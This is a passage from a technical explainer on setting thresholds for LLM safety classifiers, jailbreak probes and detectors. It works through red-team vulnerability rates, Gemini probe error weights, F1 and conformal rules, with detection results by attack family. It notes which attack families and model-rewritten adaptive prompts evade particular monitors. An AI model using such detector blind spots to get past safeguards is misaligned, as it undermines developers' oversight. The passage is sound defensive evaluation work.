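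The same logic limits false positives. The cascade can refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat, because the second stage alone is limited to that rate. It reaches 0.1% if the first stage escalates every conversation that the second would refuse. If the two stages' errors were independent and the first escalated 10% of WildChat, the cascade would refuse only 0.01%. A developer who calibrates the complete cascade can therefore often lower the second threshold to use the full budget and catch more attacks.

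In the production system, the second stage does not discard the probe's score. It combines the logits of the probe and the classifier:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combined score needs its own threshold. Suppose both classifiers' scores on benign conversations are normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5. Each classifier alone would have a 0.1% false positive rate with a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the two scores varies less, because a benign conversation that scores high on one often scores lower on the other, so its threshold for the same rate is only 2.68 of those standard deviations above the mean. A developer who kept the threshold at 3.09 would refuse only about 0.02% of benign conversations and leave most of the refusal budget unused. Attacks that score high on both classifiers still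 have a high average, and the threshold they must exceed is lower, which helps explain why combining classifiers can catch more attacks with the same budget.

In their tests on the 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues reset the threshold for each combination so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat. A probe combined with a small classifier beat a pair of ordinary classifiers, and its two sets of scores were also less correlated with each other. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used to report the results, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights were already close to the best for the probe and small classifier.

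### Vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries

For the main comparison of robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities they found. A vulnerability is high-risk if one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Since some systems received far more attempts than others, they divided the count by the number of red-team queries. The intervals below are not in the paper, and assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate:

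| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were as hard to break as the last generation, a split at least as favourable as 1 vulnerability against 13 would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as hard to break as the last generation, a split at least that favourable would occur about 4% of the time. The newer designs as a group are therefore probably more robust, but these counts aren't enough to rank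 them against each other.

The real uncertainty is larger, because queries are not independent trials. The production system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, almost two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. The higher rewards could have increased the number of vulnerabilities found per query, and the free queries could have reduced it.

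The denominator of the vulnerability rate also depends on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people who were using the programme for something else. A stricter threshold refuses more queries, so more users exceed 5% and have their queries counted. The vulnerability rate can therefore fall even if the system is no harder to break.

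The rate of 0.00505 per thousand is the number of methods that worked on most of the questions for every thousand queries from people who were trying things out, so it also does not mean that the system misses five attacks in a million. Many of those queries would have produced nothing dangerous even without a classifier. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of queries from their own programme on a model without safety training, only about 16% succeeded.

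The rate measures how much searching it takes to find a serious weakness, which a fixed set of attacks cannot show. The 7,000 exchanges give a much more precise comparison between classifiers, but the people who wrote them were attacking other systems and could not adapt to the one under test. Attackers in the live programme can adapt, but the programme tests only what its participants can find for as long as they keep trying. None of the five vulnerabilities they found was universal, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

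## A threshold set by weighting the errors: Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

A refusal budget fixes one error rate, and the other then depends on the classifier. A developer can instead decide how much each kind of error matters and pick the threshold with the smallest weighted total of errors. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

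### Weights of 50, 5 and 2

The rule takes an error rate from each of several validation sets, which are separate from both the training and the test data, and chooses the threshold t that minimises the weighted average

Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights are:

- 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false positives on benign security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked

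Kramár and colleagues reason that attacks are very rare and that the probe should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, but that an occasional false positive on a security question is acceptable.

Take three thresholds with invented error rates:

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Security questions flagged | Weighted error (50, 5, 2) | Weighted error (50, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
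| High | 0.1% | 30% | 3% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 15% | 8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Low | 2% | 8% | 20% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

For the middle threshold, the sum is (50 · 0.5 + 5 · 15 + 2 · 8)/57, or 2.0%, the lowest of the three. If missed attacks are weighted 1 instead of 5, the high threshold has the lowest sum, although it misses twice as many attacks as the middle one.

Kramár and colleagues started with that weight of 1, which seemed to produce few false positives but extremely high miss rates. They changed it once, to 5, and published both sets of results. They also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the resulting jumps confusing. In an early automated search for probe designs, they minimised the largest of several weighted errors, with a weight of 200 for ordinary false positives and 4 for missed attacks. If those two errors are the largest, the minimum is where 200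 times the false positive rate equals 4 times the miss rate, for example at 0.2% false positives and 10% misses.

The paper's overview marks only two of the datasets as validation sets, ordinary short prompts and short attacks, though another table gives validation counts for more datasets. If the overview is right, the weight of 2 affected only the comparison of finished probes on test data. The two sets contain 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks, so one missed attack adds 5/483 to the weighted sum and one flagged ordinary prompt adds 50/8,283. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the weighted sum as long as the probe flags fewer than 1.7 additional ordinary prompts for each additional attack it catches.

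The rule averages over datasets, so splitting the attacks into two datasets, each with a weight of 5, would double the total weight on missed attacks. A developer who adds a new attack family as a separate dataset therefore reduces the relative weight on false positives, perhaps without meaning to.

### From costs to a likelihood ratio

The weights have a precise meaning in decision theory. As before, let D be the detection rate, F the false positive rate and π the share of attacks in the traffic. If a missed attack costs c_miss and a false positive costs c_FP, the expected cost per input is

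π · (1 − D) · c_miss + (1 − π) · F · c_FP

as given by Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. The weight on each error rate is therefore a cost multiplied by a share of traffic. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) makes the same point, and warns that one operating point may be a poor measure of a classifier when the costs or shares are unknown.

To see which inputs to flag, consider a single input with score s. Flagging it is a mistake if it is benign, and letting it through is a mistake if it is an attack. Flagging is cheaper on average when

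P(benign | s) · c_FP < P(attack | s) · c_miss

By Bayes' theorem, P(attack | s) is proportional to π · p(s | attack), where p(s | attack) is how common that score is among attacks. Likewise, P(benign | s) is proportional to (1 − π) · p(s | benign). Substituting and rearranging gives the rule: flag the input when

p(s | attack) / p(s | benign) > c_FP · (1 − π) / (c_miss · π)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the score is among attacks than among benign inputs. The right side is the ratio of the two weights, which for the Gemini probes is 50/5, or 10. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) stresses that the two sides are independent, because the classifier determines the left side while costs and class shares determine the right. Its version also subtracts the costs of correct decisions, such as the time a reviewer spends on a real attack.

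A threshold on the score is equivalent to this rule if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. In that case, no other rule based on the score has a lower false positive rate at the same detection rate. But the ratio may not always rise with the score. In NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity filter, the highest score belonged to a benign prompt, so the best rule might let through some prompts with very high scores.

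The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there. With a ratio of 10, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate has to raise the detection rate by at least 1 percentage point. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which benign cases outnumber the others five to one. If both errors have equal weight, the slope at the best threshold is 5, and if a miss has 25 times the weight of a false alarm, it is 1/5. In the toy data, the slopes between the useful thresholds are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so a slope of 5 calls for the highest threshold, 19, and a slope of 1/5 calls for the lowest, 7.

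### What a ratio of 10 implies

The same pair of weights can express very different judgements, depending on how common attacks are. Rearranging the right side of the rule gives the number of false positives that are as bad as one missed attack:

| Attacks in traffic | Weights 50 and 5 | Weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
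| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Weighting the false positive rate at 50 and the miss rate at 5 can still put a high priority on catching attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights treat a missed attack as a thousand times worse than a false positive. At that attack rate, a prompt that scores just at the threshold has only about a 0.1% chance of being an attack.

Kramár and colleagues combine the base rate (attacks are rare) and the harm of errors (flagging ordinary users is bad) when they justify their weights. Recording the two separately would be more useful, because a developer who had recorded only the weights would not know how to adjust them if either changed. For example, if attacks rose from 1 in 10,000 prompts to 1 in 1,000 and the harm of each error stayed the same, the ratio of the weights should fall from 10:1 to 1:1.

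The weight of 2 works the same way. If refusing a security question is as bad as refusing any other benign prompt, weights of 50 and 2 imply that security questions make up about 4% of benign traffic. If their real share is higher, refusing a security question counts for less under these weights than refusing another benign prompt.

### F1, F-beta and the default of 0.5

Many developers use a standard criterion instead of choosing weights, but every such criterion implies weights of its own. F1, which combines precision and recall, is probably the most common. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes it in terms of the two error rates and the class shares:

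F1 = 2πD / ( π(1 + D) + (1 − π)F )

Here π is the share of attacks in the test set, which is usually far higher than in real traffic. A classifier that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs has an F1 of 94% if half the inputs are attacks, 62% if one in 100 is, and 2% if one in 10,000 is.

This can reverse a comparison. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested safety classifiers on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Their general set has 349 harmful prompts and 251 safe ones in each language. The first two columns below are their results for English, and the other two follow from the formula:

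| | F1 | False positive rate | Detection rate | F1 with 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-it 27B | 84.6% | 44.2% | 97% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 84.1% | 12.0% | 79% | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.6% | 13.5% | 57% | 0.8% |
| Flagging everything | 73.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |

Gemma has a slightly higher F1 than LlamaGuard while flagging nearly four times as many safe prompts. ShieldGemma has a lower F1 than a program that flags everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that flagging everything maximises F1 when a classifier's scores carry no information. They also found that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Weaker classifiers therefore get lower thresholds, so maximising F1 does not give false alarms and misses fixed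 relative weights.

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, wanted fewer false positives than F1 would give. Their detector is a small set of decision trees that read a model's activations, and they chose its threshold to maximise F-beta with β = 0.2. In terms of attacks caught (TP), benign inputs flagged (FP) and attacks missed (FN),

F-beta = (1 + β²) · TP / ( (1 + β²) · TP + β² · FN + FP )

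With a β of 0.2, a false positive counts 25 times as much as a miss in the denominator of F-beta, whereas F1 counts them equally. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F-beta equals the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β². If that maximum is 0.95, the threshold is 0.91, which is the right choice when a false positive is about 11 times as bad as a miss.

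F-beta still depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. For one model, Goren and colleagues report a precision of 98.96% and an accuracy of 98.86% on test data. If half of those prompts were harmful, the false positive rate was about 1%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 9% if only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful. The selected thresholds are also unclear, because the paper gives 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B in one place and 0.59 in another.

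A default threshold of 0.5 is right if the score is an accurate probability for the traffic being classified and both errors are equally bad. But a classifier learns its probabilities from its training data. Kramár and colleagues list 1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary prompts in their training set. A probe with accurate probabilities for that mix would give 0.5 to a prompt with a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and applying their ratio of 10 would require a threshold of 0.94.

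Tasawong and colleagues found that the default threshold was too high for their test. F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. If their scores were accurate probabilities, the half-of-F1 rule would put the best thresholds for the general English prompts above 0.36 and 0.42, respectively, so the two classifiers probably scored harmful prompts too low. Gemma's F1 barely changed with the threshold.

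A developer should not copy the 0.1, however. On a test set that is 58% harmful, maximising F1 with a best value of about 0.85 means flagging every prompt with a likelihood ratio above roughly 0.5, including some whose scores are more typical of safe prompts. The Gemini weights require a ratio of 10. These are the assumptions side by side:

| Criterion | Where the class mix comes from | How it weighs the errors |
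|---|---|---|
| Weighted error rates | The developer's weights | As the developer chooses |
| F1 | The test or validation set | Depends on the best F1 |
| F-beta, β = 0.2 | The test or validation set | Mostly against false positives |
| Default of 0.5 | Usually the training data | Equally |

### From short prompts to other test sets

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their probes on prompts unlike those used to set the thresholds. The ordinary validation prompts had nothing to do with coding, for example, while the ordinary test prompts were all about coding. For further experiments they selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. These are the test results for that design under both sets of weights:

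| | Weights 50, 5, 2 | Weights 50, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Flagged: benign security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Flagged: benign security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Flagged: benign long contexts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed: long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
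| Missed: known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Missed: adaptive red-teaming prompts | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The change in error weights may not account for all the difference between the columns. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted validation error, so changing the weights can also change which version they kept.

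The red-teaming prompts are attacks that a language model had rewritten to get past the detector. The probe missed 183 of 431, which gives a 95% interval of 38% to 47%. The threshold came from plainly worded attacks, and of those the probe missed fewer than one in ten. No weight on missed attacks can account for a kind of attack that is absent from the validation data. Rewritten attacks are hard for other detectors too: Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 20.65% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. (The best results overall came from letting Flash decide the cases where the probe was unsure.)

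Setting thresholds by weighting the errors also makes classifiers harder to compare than setting them by a refusal budget. Under the same weights, the probes flagged from 0.1% to 1.88% of ordinary prompts. The probe that flagged 1.88% also flagged 44% of benign long contexts, but it missed only 3.94% of the red-teaming prompts, so a reader who looked only at the misses would think it the best.

### The highest of 900,000 scores

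Another probe did even worse on long contexts. It scores every token in 20 ways, takes the highest score from each, and adds them up. It caught every long attack but flagged 667 of the 812 benign long contexts (82.14%), compared with 1.12% of ordinary prompts. The long contexts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, but the data used to set the threshold contained only short prompts.

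A maximum grows with the number of values it is taken from. Suppose each token of a benign text gets an independent random score, and a single token has a chance ε of exceeding the threshold. The probe flags the text if any token does, so for n tokens the false positive rate is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the developer sets the threshold to flag a share F₀ of texts with n₀ tokens, the rate at length n is

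F(n) = 1 − (1 − F₀)^(n/n₀)

whatever the distribution of the token scores. Take a threshold that flags 1% of benign texts with 1,000 tokens. If the token scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that threshold is 4.26:

| Tokens | Median of the highest score | Share of benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.46 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.81 | 9.6% |
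| 100,000 | 4.35 | 63% |
| 900,000 | 4.81 | 99.99% |

The highest score rises by only 1.6 standard deviations between 1,000 and 900,000 tokens. But the 99th percentile for short texts is about one standard deviation above their median, so the typical long text scores above the threshold. A developer can therefore learn little about long texts from a percentile of short-text scores, however many short texts they collect.

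Neighbouring tokens are not independent, because they share a topic and often a sentence. By the formula, going from 1.12% to 82.14% takes about 150 times as many independent chances to exceed the threshold. The long texts probably had more than 150 times as many tokens as the short ones, as we would expect if neighbouring tokens tend to score alike. The content of the long texts could also explain part of the increase.

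Averaging over all tokens avoids this growth but hides short attacks. In a text of 900,000 tokens, 100 attack tokens that each score 5 points above normal raise the mean by less than 0.001. The linear probe that takes the mean flagged only 0.5% of benign long contexts but missed 99.13% of long attacks.

The selected probe compromises by averaging scores over ten-token windows. Averaging ten independent scores cuts random variation by a factor of about three, while an attack that fills the window keeps its full score. The maximum over windows still grows with text length, but more slowly. A probe trained on long texts also worked, flagging 1.17% of benign long contexts and missing 1.34% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

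Raising the threshold for all inputs works poorly. When the weight on misses was reduced to 1, which raises the threshold, the 20-maximum probe still flagged 23.40% of benign long contexts, and its miss rate on the red-teaming prompts rose from 38.52% to 81.21%. Using a separate threshold for each range of lengths would avoid raising it for short prompts. But in the example with independent scores, texts of 900,000 tokens need a threshold of 5.59 for a 1% false positive rate, so an attack inside one has to score higher to be caught than an attack in a short prompt. Setting such a threshold also requires enough long benign texts to estimate the false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues list 202 for validation, and a threshold at the second-highest of 202 scores could have a true false positive rate from 0.1% to 2.7%.

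## A threshold set on curated prompts and used on real ones: jailbreak detectors compared

The Gemini probes flagged far more benign texts when those texts were much longer than the prompts used to set the threshold. The false positive rate can also rise on prompts of ordinary length that come from different people. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions from Dolly, one of the datasets in NVIDIA's collection, and then measured false positives on prompts that real users had typed into chatbots. In 15 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model they tested, the false positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of these user prompts, was more than double the target.

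### Four detectors and a perplexity baseline

Four of the detectors read a language model's internal state while it processes a prompt:

- MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) looks up the prompt's nearest neighbours in a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, separately at each layer of the model.
- GradSafe works from gradients, the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
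- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusals.
- A linear probe, trained on the same 1,600 prompts as MTK's bank, scores the activations at one layer.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that reads only the text.

MTK's measurement at each layer is an average rank. If k is the number of benign neighbours it considers and m_j is the number of malicious prompts closer than the j-th of them, then

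r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ m_j

If no malicious prompts come between the three benign neighbours, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and r is 2. If one comes between the first and second, the ranks become 1, 3 and 4, and r rises to 2.67. An outlier detector fitted to benign prompts then scores how unusual the sequence of ranks is across the layers.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported that their detector, MTK, achieved 95% detection at a 5% false positive rate on benign prompts from Dolly. When they tested rival detectors, they set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 benign prompts.

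Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five detectors on four open chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They set the thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of benign scores, using either 200 Dolly instructions or about 1,000 prompts from real users. They measured false positives on 500 other prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, and detection on twelve attack families with 19 to 500 prompts each. The attacks were published ones that nobody had tuned against these detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade them more often.

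### From 5% on Dolly to 27% on ToxicChat

On Dolly instructions it had not seen before, MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, the same thresholds gave between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The first column below gives the range over the four models for each detector. The other two columns give average detection over the twelve families after Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on ToxicChat:

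| | False positives on ToxicChat, 5% threshold from Dolly | Detection, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | Detection, 1% threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
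| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 12.1% to 25.2% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%, but it caught only 3.7% of attacks at that threshold.

Part of the cause is that Dolly supplied both the benign examples for MTK and the probe and the prompts used to set the threshold. MTK's bank contains 300 Dolly instructions, and the probe was trained on the same 300. Both detectors therefore give other Dolly instructions especially low scores, which lowers the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but the remaining instructions still resemble the examples. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no bank of examples and its rate still rose to at least 12.2%. Real users probably also write stranger prompts than the people who wrote Dolly.

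The 27.2% was measured with a threshold set on Dolly, and may not hold for MTK as its developers used it. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, the main MTK evaluation also included benign ToxicChat prompts, but the released code leaves out the step that sets the threshold, so they could not reproduce it exactly.

### Ruling out the small sample

A threshold set from only 200 prompts is imprecise, as with the 100 safe items in the earlier case, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the high rates. If the new prompts came from the same source as the 200, the true false positive rate would stay below about 8.3% in 95% of samples. Measuring that rate on only 500 prompts adds some error, which raises the limit to about 9% by their estimate. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded this limit, and most remained above the limit after a correction for the number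 of comparisons.

They also tested more directly whether sample size was to blame, by setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one. These thresholds gave lower false positive rates on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, which suggests that sample size was not to blame.

Some of the supposedly benign WildChat prompts may also have been jailbreaks, since an automatic system labelled them and could have missed some. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, although this check would miss subtler ones. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, though neither carried over exactly. A developer with no traffic of their own yet would therefore do better to start from a public chat log than from a set of written instructions.

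### What resetting the threshold costs

Resetting MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat brought its false positive rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But a higher threshold also catches fewer attacks. These are the results on Llama-2 for the other four detectors:

| | Threshold from Dolly: false positives | Detection | Threshold from ToxicChat: false positives | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
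| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

At the threshold that detected 95.4% of jailbreaks, the probe wrongly flagged 19.8% of real users' prompts. A developer who had tested only on Dolly would not have known this. Detection fell to 70.5% because the threshold was changed to bring false positives on real prompts down to 5%, not because the probe became a worse detector.

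The value of the reset depends on how the developer weighs missed jailbreaks against false positives. The lower threshold in each pair raised detection by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points for each point it added to the false positive rate. Under the weights that Google DeepMind used for the Gemini probes, an extra point of false positives must add 10 points of detection to be justified, so the reset improves all four detectors. A developer whose only response to a flagged prompt is to send it to a second check might prefer the lower thresholds from Dolly, provided that check can handle a fifth of benign traffic.

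At a target false positive rate of 1%, the results are poor. Among detectors that read the model's internals, the probe on Llama-3 had the best average, catching 41.6% of jailbreaks. MTK on the same model caught only 17.4%, although its average AUROC of 0.962 was the highest of all. AUROC mostly reflects performance at higher false positive rates, as Prompt Guard's results showed.

The detectors also missed the 1% target by different amounts. On the 500 test prompts, the probe on Llama-3 flagged two, or 0.4%, while MTK on Vicuna flagged ten, or 2.0%. MTK's best result at this target, 36.9%, was on Vicuna, where it had twice the intended false positives. With so few flagged prompts, the ranking of the better detectors at 1% is quite uncertain.

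### Detection by attack family

All these detection rates are averages over twelve families, and each family counts equally whether it has 19 prompts or 500. The averages hide very uneven results. These are MTK's detection rates for the five largest differences in kind among the families, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of ToxicChat scores:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
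| SAA (attacks with an added suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (requests in a harmless-looking structure) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (requests reworded by a language model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

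On Llama-3, MTK has the best average of the four detectors, 74.2%, but it catches only one SAA prompt in 500. An attacker who knows this can use SAA, and the average doesn't show how well MTK detects that attack.

MTK scores SAA attacks on Llama-2 above most benign prompts, with an AUROC of 0.942. If benign and attack scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC would mean about 73% detection at MTK's actual false positive rate of 5.4%. MTK detected only 11.4%, but lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reached 7.6% raised detection to 100%.

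Most of the SAA attack scores are bunched just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly, so that the false positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, flags 38 of the 500 benign prompts instead of 27, but it also catches another 443 of the 500 SAA prompts. If the attack scores followed a normal distribution, they would be spread over a wide range, and such a small change in the threshold would change detection only a little.

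The SAA prompts in the MTK release all make the same underlying request, so they resemble each other closely, and that could have caused the bunching. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests in the same format. MTK caught 11.2% of those on Llama-2, so varying the requests did not help.

When scores are bunched like this, sampling error in the threshold can decide whether a developer catches a family at all. Suppose MTK catches every SAA prompt only once its true false positive rate reaches 7.6%. If developers each set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on 200 benign prompts from real users, roughly one in ten would end up at or above that rate by chance. Those developers would report 100% detection of SAA, while most others would report very little, despite using the same detector and procedure. Reporting detection rates at a few neighbouring thresholds,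 rather than at just one, would reveal this sensitivity.

Detection of SAA on Llama-3, by contrast, stays near zero under small changes to the threshold. Some other failures come from how the detector ranks prompts. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 has an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA, meaning it scores a benign prompt above an attack 91% of the time, and no threshold with a useful false positive rate would help.

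A high AUROC often came with low detection. Of the 16 combinations that use a model's internals, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and detection below 20%. Without SAA, the count falls to nine, and Zulu was such a family in eight of them.

An average can also hide how well a detector works on one kind of attack. Windowed perplexity never averaged more than 25.2% detection on any model, even with a 5% target. But with a 1% target it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, where the other detectors caught almost none. A developer might well want to use it alongside one of them, for the same reason that NVIDIA offers a separate check for gibberish.

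### Changing the bank instead of the threshold

Since MTK's scores depend on its bank, a developer could try to fix a weak family by adding examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts with prompts in the SAA format, kept them separate from the test prompts, and reset the threshold each time. The results are averages over three versions of the bank:

| | SAA detection, before and after | Average of the other eleven families, before and after |
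|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% to 70.6% | 61.0% to 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% to 100% | 78.5% to 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% to 32.4% | 47.2% to 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% to 100% | 56.3% to 49.2% |

On Vicuna, the new bank raised detection of SAA prompts from almost none to all of them but reduced detection of other families. The average over all twelve families hides both changes, because it rose only from 51.7% to 53.4%. On Mistral, the new bank sharply reduced detection of the other families and did not improve detection of SAA.

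Drawing a new random bank, with the test prompts and everything else fixed, also moved Mistral's SAA detection anywhere from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% across 50 seeds. The 100% in the family table comes from the seed that the MTK release specifies for Mistral. The specified seeds ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other, so the published results are close to the best that MTK gives. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how those seeds were chosen.

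### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a branch of statistics that gives a guarantee about thresholds without assuming any particular distribution of scores. For a safety classifier, it starts by comparing a new score s with n benign calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The system flags an input when p is at most the target rate a. For the ten benign toy scores, a new input that scores 14 has one calibration score above it, so p is 2/11, or 18%. An input that scores 19 has none above it, so p is 1/11, or 9.1%. With a target of 10%, the system flags only the second input.

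In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this rule to stop an image generator early when a prompt seems unsafe. With 200 safe calibration prompts and a target of 7.5%, the rule flags a prompt if at most 14 calibration scores are at or above its own. They point out that p is a rank, not the probability that the prompt is benign. A p of 1% means the score is unusually high for a benign prompt, but how likely the prompt is to be an attack also depends on the base rate. Their main detection results, however, use a separate threshold, chosen to give exactly 5% false positives on the 300 benign test prompts. Those results compare the detectors' scores fairly but don't test the conformal rule.

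The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the scores is the same regardless of their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If a developer shuffles a month of benign traffic and splits it in two, the shuffle makes the scores in the two halves exchangeable, but next month's scores may not be exchangeable with those in either half.

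The proof, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give in a slightly more general form, is short:

1. Put the new benign score together with the n calibration scores. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to be the highest of the n + 1, the second-highest, and so on down to the lowest.
2. If there are no ties, p is the new score's position from the top divided by n + 1.
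3. So p is at most a only when the new score is in one of the top a · (n + 1) positions, rounded down. The chance of that is at most a.
4. Ties can only make p larger, so they cannot raise the false positive rate above a.

The proof holds even if the classifier is bad. If its scores were random noise, the false positive rate would still be at most a, and the detection rate would be about the same as the false positive rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) applies the rule to Detoxify on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. With a target false positive rate of 10%, it flags 70% of the toxic comments, and that detection rate depends on how well Detoxify separates toxic comments from the rest.

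The 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. Without it, any score above all the calibration scores would have a p of zero, and the system would flag it at any target, even though a benign input has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring that high. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the correction makes little difference. The plain 95th percentile gives an average false positive rate of 11/201, or 5.5%, if the system flags only scores strictly above it, and the conformal threshold gives 10/201, or just under 5%. With 50 calibration prompts and a 1% target, p is always at least 1/51, or about 2%, so the system never flags anything. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration prompts.

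### What "on average over calibration sets" means

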